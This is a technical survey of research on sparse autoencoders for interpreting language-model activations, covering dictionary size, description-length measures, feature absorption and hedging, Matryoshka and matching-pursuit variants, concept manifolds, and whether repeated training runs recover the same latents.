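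Leask and colleagues conclude that small SAEs are incomplete and that many latents in large ones are not atomic, so no single size gives a canonical set of units. They do not know whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. Their tests support this advice. When they used a single latent to classify texts from eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied across datasets. They studied only two language models, and no SAEs as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

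### Does a decomposition show that a latent is a compound?

The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain compounds. The meta-SAE explains only 55 per cent of the variance of the atoms.

This is still far more than chance would give. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 per cent of a random 768-dimensional vector. A decomposition into four parts is more informative than one into many, because any vector in 768 dimensions can be written exactly as a sum of 768 suitable others. The atoms clearly share some structure, but a coarser dictionary can find shared structure even among units that have no parts.

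In the example of three colours and three shapes, the network might instead have nine separate features, one for each combination, all at right angles to each other. It would have no feature for blue or square alone. Averaging the three blue directions gives a "blue" atom, and the same method gives an atom for each of the other colours and shapes. These six atoms are the parts one would expect if the nine features were compounds. The best weighted sum of "blue" and "square" reproduces half the squared length of the blue-square direction, even though that direction is indivisible by construction. If the network had built blue square by adding blue to square, the sum would reproduce all of it. A meta-SAE that explains 55 per cent of the variance could therefore result from either kind of network, or a mixture.

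This example is unfair to Leask and colleagues in one respect. If the nine directions were at right angles, an SAE would have no reason to group them by colour and shape rather than at random. Meta-latents that make sense to a reader are evidence that the atoms of related latents lie closer together. But atoms can lie close together without sharing a component. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features have similar directions when they have similar effects on what the network predicts. Several features for full stops, for example, would all lead the network to predict a space and a capital letter. Einstein's direction may be close to those of other physicists because similar words follow their names, even if none of these directions contains a "scientist" component.

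It therefore matters whether the atom's unexplained remainder affects the network. Four of the six descriptions for Einstein (scientist, famous, German, and a name starting with E) fit the immunologist Paul Ehrlich equally well. If the remainder is only noise, the latent is a compound that the SAE could have left out. If the remainder has its own effect, such as making "relativity" more likely, the latent represents something that its supposed parts do not. We could test this by adding the parts and the remainder separately to the network's activation vectors and comparing the outputs. Leask and colleagues judged the decompositions by reconstruction error and descriptions, neither of which can show whether the remainder has such an effect.

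A shorter list is also not necessarily more basic. The meta-SAE's size was itself a choice, and a size other than 2,304 would presumably have split the Einstein latent into different parts. The disagreement between sizes shows that SAE training does not return a unique list, but not which list, if any, contains the atoms.

### Choosing the size by counting bits

If training alone does not settle the size, perhaps a measure of economy can. *Interpretability as Compression* treats an SAE as a way of sending activation vectors to someone else. The sender transmits a code for each vector, and also the decoder that turns the codes back into approximate vectors. The decoder has to go out only once, so with enough vectors the codes account for nearly all the bits. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit its strength, which takes B bits, and which of the D latents it is, which takes log₂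 D bits. If L latents are active on average and we leave out the decoder, the total description length is at most about

L(B + log₂ D) bits

per activation vector. Increasing the dictionary size usually reduces L but raises log₂ D. With B = 7, the formula gives the GPT-2 figures mentioned earlier, except in the last row.

| What the sender transmits for one token | Items | Bits per item | Total bits |
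|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 activation values | 768 | 7 | 5,376 |
| Code from an SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 7 + 14.6 | 1,405 |
| One atom from a dictionary with an atom for every sequence of 128 tokens | 1 | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

The earlier figure of 13,993 bits for the last row is 7 multiplied by 1,999, but the paper's formula adds the two numbers. The SAE still needs the fewest bits, but its advantage over the sparsest possible code is much smaller than it appears from the published figure. The comparison also favours the SAE by allowing it some error, since it reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance.

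The same idea can decide whether a combination deserves its own latent. Suppose that properties A and B are each present in 10 per cent of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". If a latent is active with probability p, the average cost of saying whether it is active is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The cost of the whole code is the sum over the latents.

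| Inputs with both A and B | Active latents per input, two or three latents | Bits per input, two or three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 or 0.19 | 0.938 or 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 or 0.15 | 0.938 or 0.859 |

The three latents give a sparser code in both rows, but they use fewer bits only in the second, where A and B occur together often enough to justify a separate latent for the combination.

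The paper tests the method on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs of different sizes but the same reconstruction error. The narrowest SAEs learned small fragments of digits and the widest learned nearly whole digits. The total number of bits was lowest at intermediate widths, where the latents looked like pen strokes that could occur in several digits. This result is sensible, but most people would already have expected digits to consist of strokes. Bricken and colleagues had tried a measure of total information on their language model but abandoned it because it did not generally match how interpretable the latents seemed. In some cases it gave better scores to codes with hundreds of active latents because their reconstruction was more accurate. The digit experiment avoids that particular problem by holding the error fixed.

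However, counting bits does not reliably prevent compounds. Suppose every input has one of a hundred colours and one of a hundred shapes, all equally likely and independent. Using the formula for H(p), the 200 separate latents require 200 × H(0.01), or 16.2 bits, while the 10,000 combinations require 10,000 × H(0.0001), or 14.7 bits. The compounds require fewer bits because the measure codes each latent separately, ignoring that only one colour and one shape can be present. This adds extra bits twice for the separate latents, once for colour and once for shape, but only once for the combinations.

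These counts leave out the decoder, which takes more bits to send when the dictionary is larger. In 768 dimensions, with 7 bits for each number, the 9,800 extra atoms would take about 53 million bits. At a saving of 1.4 bits per input, the compounds would make up for this after about 37 million inputs, and SAE training sets are usually larger than that. With an atom for every sequence of 128 tokens, however, the dictionary would take far more bits than it could save.

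A shorter code would use the relations between concepts. Since every bird is an animal, we could first encode whether an animal is present and, only if it is, whether it is a bird. The paper shows that this takes fewer bits than separate latents for "bird" and "any other animal", even though more latents are active. But an ordinary SAE cannot make one latent depend on another.

### Hidden mixtures and duplicates

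Both bits and reconstruction error are totals for the whole dictionary, so they can hide problems in the latents that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) consider what would make a dictionary a set of "atomic interpretable units". Ideally, latents and concepts would match one to one, which gives four criteria: no two latents represent the same concept, every concept has a latent, no latent mixes concepts, and no latent is dead. They add a fifth criterion, that only a few latents should be active at once, because people can't follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

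Applying the criteria requires assuming a level of detail at which to count concepts. If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are concepts, some concepts must be missing or share a latent, and if it has more, some latents must be dead or duplicates. Zhang and Wang refer to an ideal number of concepts for a layer, but the criteria don't provide a way to find it.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 latents. Earlier evaluations usually gave every latent equal weight, although a few latents contribute a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents contributed 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input. They defined a latent's *dominance* as its average share of the total activation, and compared the most dominant quarter of latents with the rest.

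The test for mixed concepts uses a language model to describe a latent from inputs that activate it strongly. A judge, also a language model, is given the description and three new inputs with low, medium and high activation, and ranks the inputs by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The judge ranked them correctly in 61.8 per cent of trials with the most dominant latents and 64.1 per cent with the others. The difference is small, but accuracy was lower for the dominant latents in 65 per cent of the SAEs. The gap was about five percentage points for TopK SAEs and was not significant for two of the seven architectures.

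A latent may score low without mixing several concepts, since a broad concept may be harder to describe. But the difference remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that were active equally often. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, so they needed no judge, and the dominant latents were again less specific to a single concept.

Pairs of atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.7 counted as duplicates. In the median SAE, the most dominant latents had 1.64 times as many duplicates as the average active latent. Duplicates can survive training because the objective favors sparse codes, and merging two latents with similar atoms makes the code sparser only if they are active on the same inputs.

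Zhang and Wang call this second pattern *feature sharding*, and give an example from an SAE with about 65,000 latents for the small language model Pythia-160M. One latent is active on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times. The cosine between their atoms is 0.74. When the researchers added each atom to the network's activation vectors at places where neither latent was active, the effects on the output were very similar. Of all the latent pairs with similar atoms that they examined, about 22 per cent were active in largely separate places. In another 15 per cent, one latent was active mostly where the other was also active. This overlap is compatible with feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers instead.

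The two latents in the example could be redundant or a useful case of feature splitting, depending on how we count concepts. Their effects on the network's output suggest a single concept, something like "determiner", which the SAE has needlessly split. But "the" and "whose" are different words with almost separate extensions, and a linguist might find it useful to have a latent for each.

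## Nested, correlated and continuous concepts (from 2024)

Even if an SAE had exactly as many latents as a layer has concepts, the result might not be unique. Some concepts occur only with others, as "tennis" occurs only with "sport". Others are merely correlated, and some, such as the days of the week, may not correspond to single directions. An SAE can fail on such concepts for different reasons. Several dictionaries may be equally good, in which case better training would not help. The training objective may favour a wrong dictionary, or training may get stuck before it reaches the best one.

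### When one concept never occurs without another

Let feature i be that a word starts with S, and let feature j be that the word is "short". Write a_i and a_j for their directions, and z_i and z_j for their strengths. For any number λ,

z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + λz_j) a_i + z_j (a_j − λa_i)

The right-hand side keeps the general atom a_i, replaces the specific atom a_j with a_j − λa_i, and changes the weight of a_i to compensate. This activates no extra atom, because the general atom is already active whenever the specific one is. Different values of λ therefore give different exact dictionaries.

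The table shows the codes for the word "short" if both features have strength 1, their directions are at right angles, and we scale every atom to length one.

| λ | Specific atom before scaling | Weight of general atom | Weight of specific atom | Active atoms | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a_j − a_i | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 3.41 |
| 0 | a_j | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | a_j + 0.5a_i | 0.5 | 1.12 | 2 | 1.62 |
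| −1 | a_j + a_i | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Every row reconstructs the word exactly with a dictionary of two atoms. For any λ above −1, the code also uses two atoms, so these dictionaries have the same error, size and number of active atoms. At −1, the general atom's weight is zero, so the code uses only one atom. Below −1, its weight would have to be negative, which an ordinary SAE does not allow.

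An objective that rewards short codes therefore favours the last row, in which the general latent means "starts with S, unless the word is *short*". This is called feature absorption, and it happens because the absorbed dictionary scores better on the objective, not because training failed. An L1 penalty also breaks the tie among the other rows, since the sum of the weights falls steadily as λ goes from 1 to −1.

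If feature j ever occurred without feature i, the data would settle the choice of λ, because only λ = 0 could represent j exactly with a single atom. But the word "short" always starts with S, so this is a form of the companionship difficulty that more text cannot fix. Other words that start with S do determine a_i, and the specific latent is active on the right inputs in every row. The data don't determine the direction of the specific atom, or whether the general latent is active on "short".

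*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows this pattern in artificial data with four orthogonal features. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent was inactive whenever both were present, and the specific feature's atom took on the general feature's direction.

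The full reduction is possible only if the two features' strengths keep a fixed ratio, so Chanin and colleagues also let the strength of the general feature vary. With both features at 1, the general latent had an activation of 0.22 and the specific one 1.27. The identity gives these numbers for λ = −0.78. It also correctly predicts that the general latent's activation falls to 0.12 when its feature drops to 0.9, and to zero when the feature drops to 0.75. In another version, the specific feature occurred alone 5 per cent of the time. The activations then fit a λ of about −0.33, at which the SAE can no longer exactly reconstruct the specific feature when it occurs alone. The dictionaries therefore no longer reconstruct equally well, and the L1 penalty has led to a smaller sum of weights but some reconstruction error.

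### Absorption in a spelling task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a task with known answers. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters and asked it for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation values) and found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

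No SAE matched the probes. In SAEs with few active latents, the first-letter latents were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. With many active latents, the opposite was true.

In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, one seemed to stand for "starts with S" but was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent. Once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from its atom, switching it off had hardly any effect. This is good evidence that the network used the S direction for "short" too, and that the "starts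 with S" latent was inactive because of a flaw in the dictionary rather than in the network.

Chanin and colleagues then defined the absorption rate as the share of words the probe classified correctly for which all the letter's own latents were inactive and one other latent, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. It varied considerably between letters, but absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma-2-2B and some of their own for two other models. The true rate is probably higher, because the definition leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the general latent is only weakened. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where the network has already moved the first-letter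 information to a later position in the text.

Absorption gets worse with width because a larger SAE has more specific latents that can take over cases from more general ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent.

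### Too few latents, or too few active ones

A narrow SAE avoids some absorption but can mix correlated features in one latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more frequent one. They then made the second feature depend on the first. The first occurred in 25 per cent of inputs, and the second in a fifth of those. The latent now pointed partly towards the second feature, with a component about a quarter as large as its component along the first.

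The reconstruction error explains this *feature hedging*. If we ignore the SAE's offsets, an atom that points exactly at the first feature has an average squared error of 0.050. Tilting it 13 degrees towards the second feature raises the error slightly on most of the inputs that activate it but lowers the error a lot on the rest, so the average falls to 0.038. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before. Features that are merely correlated can also produce hedging, and features that tend to exclude each other produce a negative component. In both cases, an SAE with two latents recovered the true features.

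To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. They compared the original atoms in the two SAEs. If an old atom was a hedge, it should lose some of the direction that now has its own latent. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536. The test may also count ordinary feature splitting, since a broad latent's atom would also move when a new latent takes over some of its cases.

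Making the dictionary smaller to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. Both problems occur because the wrong dictionary scores better than the right one, not because the two tie or optimisation fails.

Choosing the wrong k has a similar effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so k is the average number kept per input and need not be a whole number. Their artificial data had five orthogonal features, with two active on average and one correlated with each of the other four. With k = 2, the SAE recovered all five. With k = 1.8, even an SAE that started from the correct dictionary moved away from it, and the atoms for those four features acquired a component of the feature they were correlated with.

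In a larger example with 50 features and 11 active on average, they tried k = 5, 11 and 18. The SAE learned the correct features at k = 11. At k = 5, every latent was mixed, but the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to the same k. They also proved that when k is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training tends to move away from it. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to choose a mixed dictionary over the correct one.

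At k = 18, many latents were still correct. This case is closer to a tie because the true dictionary already reconstructs everything with 11 atoms on average, and the objective does not penalise using more.

In a further experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed k gradually during training so that it ended at the correct value of 11. The SAE found the true features when k started at 20, but when k started at 2, it still had many wrong features at the end. This was a failure of training, because the objective no longer favoured those features.

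Nobody knows the correct k for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms, since mixed atoms share components and are therefore more similar. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true k. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when k fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at a k of about 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that involve predicting a property from a few latents. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents.

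There is not enough evidence to conclude that a typical activation vector contains 200 concepts. On one layer of Gemma, the average cosine was nearly constant over a wide range of k. On another layer, some latents seemed purer at k = 750 than at k = 200, while others seemed more mixed, so a single k may not suit them all. In the spelling task, the first-letter latents were clearest with roughly 25 to 100 active latents.

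### Nested dictionaries and step-by-step encoders

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent absorption. The latents have a fixed order. The first few hundred, for example, must reconstruct every activation vector by themselves, and the same applies to the first few thousand and so on up to the full dictionary. The training objective is the sum of all these reconstruction errors.

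This penalises absorption. With the earlier frequencies of 25 per cent for the general feature and 5 per cent for the specific one, if the general latent must reconstruct the input alone, its average error doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 when it is inactive whenever the specific feature is present. In artificial data with a tree of features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly, while an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents showed absorption. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and were better at classifying inputs and erasing chosen concepts, but their reconstructions were slightly less accurate and they took somewhat longer to train.

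A less obvious drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is hedging, in which a general latent partly mixes in a more specific feature. The first latents act as a narrow SAE, so the objective that keeps the general latent active also rewards this mixing. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the reconstruction errors of the inner dictionaries an adjustable weight. In artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 made hedging and absorption roughly cancel and left a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested sizes and found that giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores, though one test favoured higher values. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance every pair of features. A Matryoshka SAE thus favours one dictionary among otherwise equally good ones,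 but which one depends on the sizes and weights the researcher chooses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the ordering does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

Another remedy is to change the encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) starts from evidence that general concepts are orthogonal to specific ones, while specific concepts under the same general concept may overlap. An ordinary encoder computes every atom's weight from the activation vector at once, so overlapping atoms interfere with one another. The paper's MP-SAE instead uses matching pursuit, which finds the atom with the largest inner product with the vector, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, it does not recompute the earlier weights.

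On artificial trees of concepts, the MP-SAE preserved the similarities within each level and the right angles between levels. The other SAEs did not, including one trained with a hierarchical objective. Researchers can also add steps after training without increasing the error. But the MP-SAE must search the dictionary again for each active atom, while an ordinary encoder needs only one pass. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a stronger encoder could find features that the network itself cannot use, and that worry applies here.

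Matching pursuit alone does not remove the tie in the nesting identity. Given "short" and the absorbed dictionary, it would select the absorbed atom first, because that atom's inner product with the vector is 1.41, compared with 1 for the general atom. That single step would reconstruct the word perfectly. The good results on artificial trees must therefore depend on what the MP-SAE learns in training.

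*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) helps explain how the encoder's form affects the choice. It measures the *effective interference* between two atoms as the cosine between them multiplied by the average product of their activations. Two atoms that are close together therefore have no effective interference if they are never active at the same time.

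They then consider an encoder with no offset that uses the atoms as its weights. If its codes are optimal and varied enough, atoms that are active together must be at right angles. Applied to the nesting identity, this condition excludes every λ above −1 except 0. It does not exclude −1, because the two latents are then never active together, and a TopK encoder that keeps one latent can produce exactly those codes. The choice of 0 is correct only if the network's own features are at right angles. If their cosine were 0.3, the condition would select λ = 0.3 instead. Ordinary SAEs have separate encoder weights and offsets, which allow atoms that are active together to overlap, and the experiments on a small language model were consistent with this. Effective interference therefore adds no new source of ties, but it shows that the encoder's design can break an existing tie, though not always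 correctly.

### Testing whether SAEs learn hierarchies

If dictionaries contain general and specific concepts, their latents should behave accordingly. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, drew up requirements for a graph that links each general latent, or parent, to more specific ones, its children. Each latent should be interpretable, a child should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should resemble one another. Four further requirements concern activations:

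- Whenever "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be active too.
- When both are active, "tennis" should usually be at least as strong.
- When "tennis" is active, at least one of its children often should be.
- The strength of "tennis" should rise with the strength of its active children.

They turned these requirements into scores that need no known hierarchy and applied them to several kinds of SAE trained on images. The latents generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but absorption systematically damaged those hierarchies. Absorption occurred in both the hard form and a soft form, in which the parent latent stays active but its activation falls as the child's rises.

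The nesting identity explains soft absorption. With λ = −0.5 and a general feature that always has strength 1, the general latent's activation falls from 0.75 to 0.5 to 0.25 as the specific feature's strength rises from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5. The fit and the number of active atoms match those of the correct dictionary, so the two solutions can tie for a TopK SAE. Hard absorption, by contrast, uses one fewer active atom.

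But the activation scores cannot reliably identify the correct dictionary. If the two features vary independently in strength when both are present, parent and child are uncorrelated in the correct dictionary. They are positively correlated in the wrong dictionary with λ = 1, because the general weight is then z_i + z_j, so the wrong dictionary would get the better score. The scores are useful for detecting absorption but less useful for ruling out the opposite distortion.

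### Concepts that lie on a curve

The concepts discussed so far each had one direction, but some concepts vary continuously or in a cycle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined the activation vectors of Llama-3.1-8B for texts that differed mainly in one such concept. The days of the week lay around a circle, and ages, temperatures and colours also formed smooth shapes. Such a curved, low-dimensional set of points is a *manifold*. When the researchers moved a vector gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly and predictably. The predictability is more informative than the smoothness, because some smoothness is expected along any path, since small changes to a vector make small changes to the output.

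Suppose the activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin. With positive weights, three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly, using at most two at a time. Two atoms would not be enough, because they can represent only the points in the wedge between them. Rotating the three atoms by any angle gives an equally good dictionary. If Monday is at 0 degrees, a dictionary with atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees represents it with one atom. A dictionary with atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees represents it as the sum of the atoms at 60 and 300 degrees, so whether Monday has its own atom depends on the rotation.

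Rotated dictionaries still fit equally well when we add more atoms. With 24 atoms evenly spaced around the circle and one atom used per point, the largest error is 13 per cent of the radius for every rotation. An L1 penalty does not favour any rotation either, because the average sum of weights is the same for all of them. Only uneven data can make one rotation better than the others. For example, if the vectors were tightly clustered at seven points, seven atoms would represent them with one atom per vector, and no other seven directions would do as well.

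Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of atoms spans the subspace that contains the manifold and is active for every point. In *tiling*, each atom covers a small region, so one atom might cover late Tuesday and another early Wednesday. They prove that capture follows if the reconstruction error is low, some k atoms span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, and the absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1).

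For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Representing a circle around the origin with positive weights takes at least three atoms, and any three atoms in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, so the circle cannot meet this condition. Even where the theorem applies, it identifies which atoms of a given dictionary represent the manifold. It does not imply that another dictionary would have the same atoms.

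In artificial data made from several manifolds in 128 dimensions, SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capture when k was about 4. With a smaller k, unrelated groups of latents split each manifold. With a larger k, many redundant latents were active for every point, which the researchers call *dilution*. Their SAEs for language models also mixed capture and tiling in this fragmented way. But the researchers could often recover the manifolds afterwards by finding groups of latents whose activity was strongly related, because they tended either to be active together or to exclude each other. In the artificial data, these groups reproduced the shapes of all the manifolds.

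Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds may explain why separate training runs give different but equally valid dictionaries. The circle example shows that this can happen, but not how much of the disagreement between runs it explains. If manifolds explain much of it, atoms that have no match in another run should still belong to groups that span the same subspaces as groups in that run.

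## Whether repeated training finds the same dictionary (from 2025)

Researchers need to measure the disagreement between training runs to find out how much of it manifolds explain. Published estimates of this disagreement differ widely, partly because researchers count matches in different ways.

### Measuring agreement

Two SAEs can learn the same atoms in a different order, so researchers have to pair the atoms before comparing them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. A simpler method pairs each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, so several atoms can have the same partner. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that both methods count nearly the same atoms as matched.

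The next step is to summarise the cosines by their mean or by the share above a threshold. Suppose two SAEs have four atoms each.

| Cosines of the four pairs | Mean | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% |

The mean is the same in both rows, but the first pair of SAEs shares two atoms and the second shares four or none, depending on the threshold. The usual threshold, a cosine of 0.7, allows an angle of about 46 degrees. That is still much closer than chance would typically produce, because in 768 dimensions the nearest of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

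The choice of criterion can greatly change the measured agreement between dictionaries. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE for Gemma-2-2B on 5 million tokens and another on 500 million. They matched the latents twice, once by encoder direction and once by atom. Both matches gave the same counterpart for 66.6 per cent of latents, but only 2.2 per cent also had cosine similarities above 0.7 in both matches. When the shorter run used 50 million tokens, these figures were 83.5 and 28.9 per cent, although its reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token run.

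The looser criterion can pair largely unrelated latents. In one pair from another type of SAE, the first latent responded to the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, and the second to mathematical formatting. In two of the three printed examples, including this one, the paired latents had the same position in their SAEs. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights, which would make counterparts easier to find.

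Comparing atoms does not show whether two SAEs use them on the same inputs. To measure this code overlap, researchers match the latents of the two SAEs, count the matched latents active in both on an input, and divide by the number active in at least one. If each SAE has 40 active latents on an input and 20 of them match, the code overlap is 20/60, or one third.

### How many latents return with a new seed

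Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder and matching by atom both gave the same counterpart, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, the SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. The cosines formed a high group and a low group, so the result resembles the first row of the table more than the second.

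Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, each had 131,072 latents but shared only 30 per cent of them. On Pythia, agreement fell as the dictionary size or k increased and rose with longer training. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activation vectors, not a complete list of the network's features.

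Song and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion using the same language model. Their TopK SAEs had 16,384 latents, and the mean absolute cosine between matched atoms was 0.80. About 83 per cent of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. A language model compared descriptions of the latents in 20 of these pairs and rated their similarity at 8.3 out of 10 on average, against less than 2 for pairs with cosines below 0.12. The mean cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

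Several differences in method favour the higher figure. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, compared atoms but not encoder directions, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. They also reported a mean, to which poor matches still contribute. Using a mean cannot explain the whole gap, however. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose two matches gave the same counterpart and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall mean was below 0.72. The two studies also used different layers, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement varies between layers. Song and colleagues trained on only 500 million tokens, which should have lowered their figure.

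The two papers also differ on which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between runs with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK, and Song and colleagues found the reverse. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov's team trained many SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs had an atom whose cosine similarity to the latent's own atom was at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did.

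| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Changing the threshold changed these shares but not which of the two types had the larger share. The results may conflict because Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many rarely active latents, which lowered its mean. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term to revive inactive latents.

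The ReLU SAEs were more stable but reconstructed activations less accurately. Their stability also may not mean that they are closer to the network's features. In the earlier example of "short" and "starts with S", an L1 penalty broke a tie between exact dictionaries in favour of a wrong one. If this happens often, ReLU SAEs could agree more because they learn the same wrong features.

Experiments on artificial data confirm that agreement between runs can be higher or lower than accuracy. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 known directions, the mean cosine was 0.95 with the true directions but only 0.77 between runs. The first figure includes just the 80 best-matching latents, while the second also includes 80 spare ones with nothing definite to match. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary SAEs in their experiment with 100 known atoms, where the mean cosine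 was 0.57 between runs and 0.48 with the true atoms.

### What happens to the atoms that do not return

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents. When they extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell, but only to about 8 per cent. The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones, on 0.18 per cent of tokens against 0.44 per cent, and they responded more often to punctuation or fragments of words. To compensate for the difference in frequency, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but switching off the unstable latents still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions.

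Individual unstable atoms rarely reappeared across runs, but together they spanned roughly the same space each time. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable atoms described a second run's unstable atoms almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. This would be expected if each run produced different axes within the same space.

Artificial data show how this can happen. The researchers generated vectors in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, with eight active at a time. Eighty of the directions were generic. The other 20 lay in a single plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for them. SAEs recovered the generic directions almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

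The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the subspace is large. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective dimension of the unstable atoms at about 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 460. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably. Confirming the manifold explanation would require finding small groups of unstable atoms that span the same few dimensions in different runs. The researchers accept that they have identified one possible mechanism and have not shown that it accounts for every unstable latent.

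### The same atoms with different codes

Two runs could learn identical atoms and still describe inputs differently. Suppose both dictionaries have atoms in the directions (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for blue, (2, 1) for reddish purple and (1, 2) for bluish purple. The point (3, 3) is three parts red and three parts blue, but it is also (2, 1) + (1, 2). One SAE could encode it with red and blue, and another with the two purples. Their codes for this point would have an overlap of 0, even though the similarity of their dictionaries would be 1.

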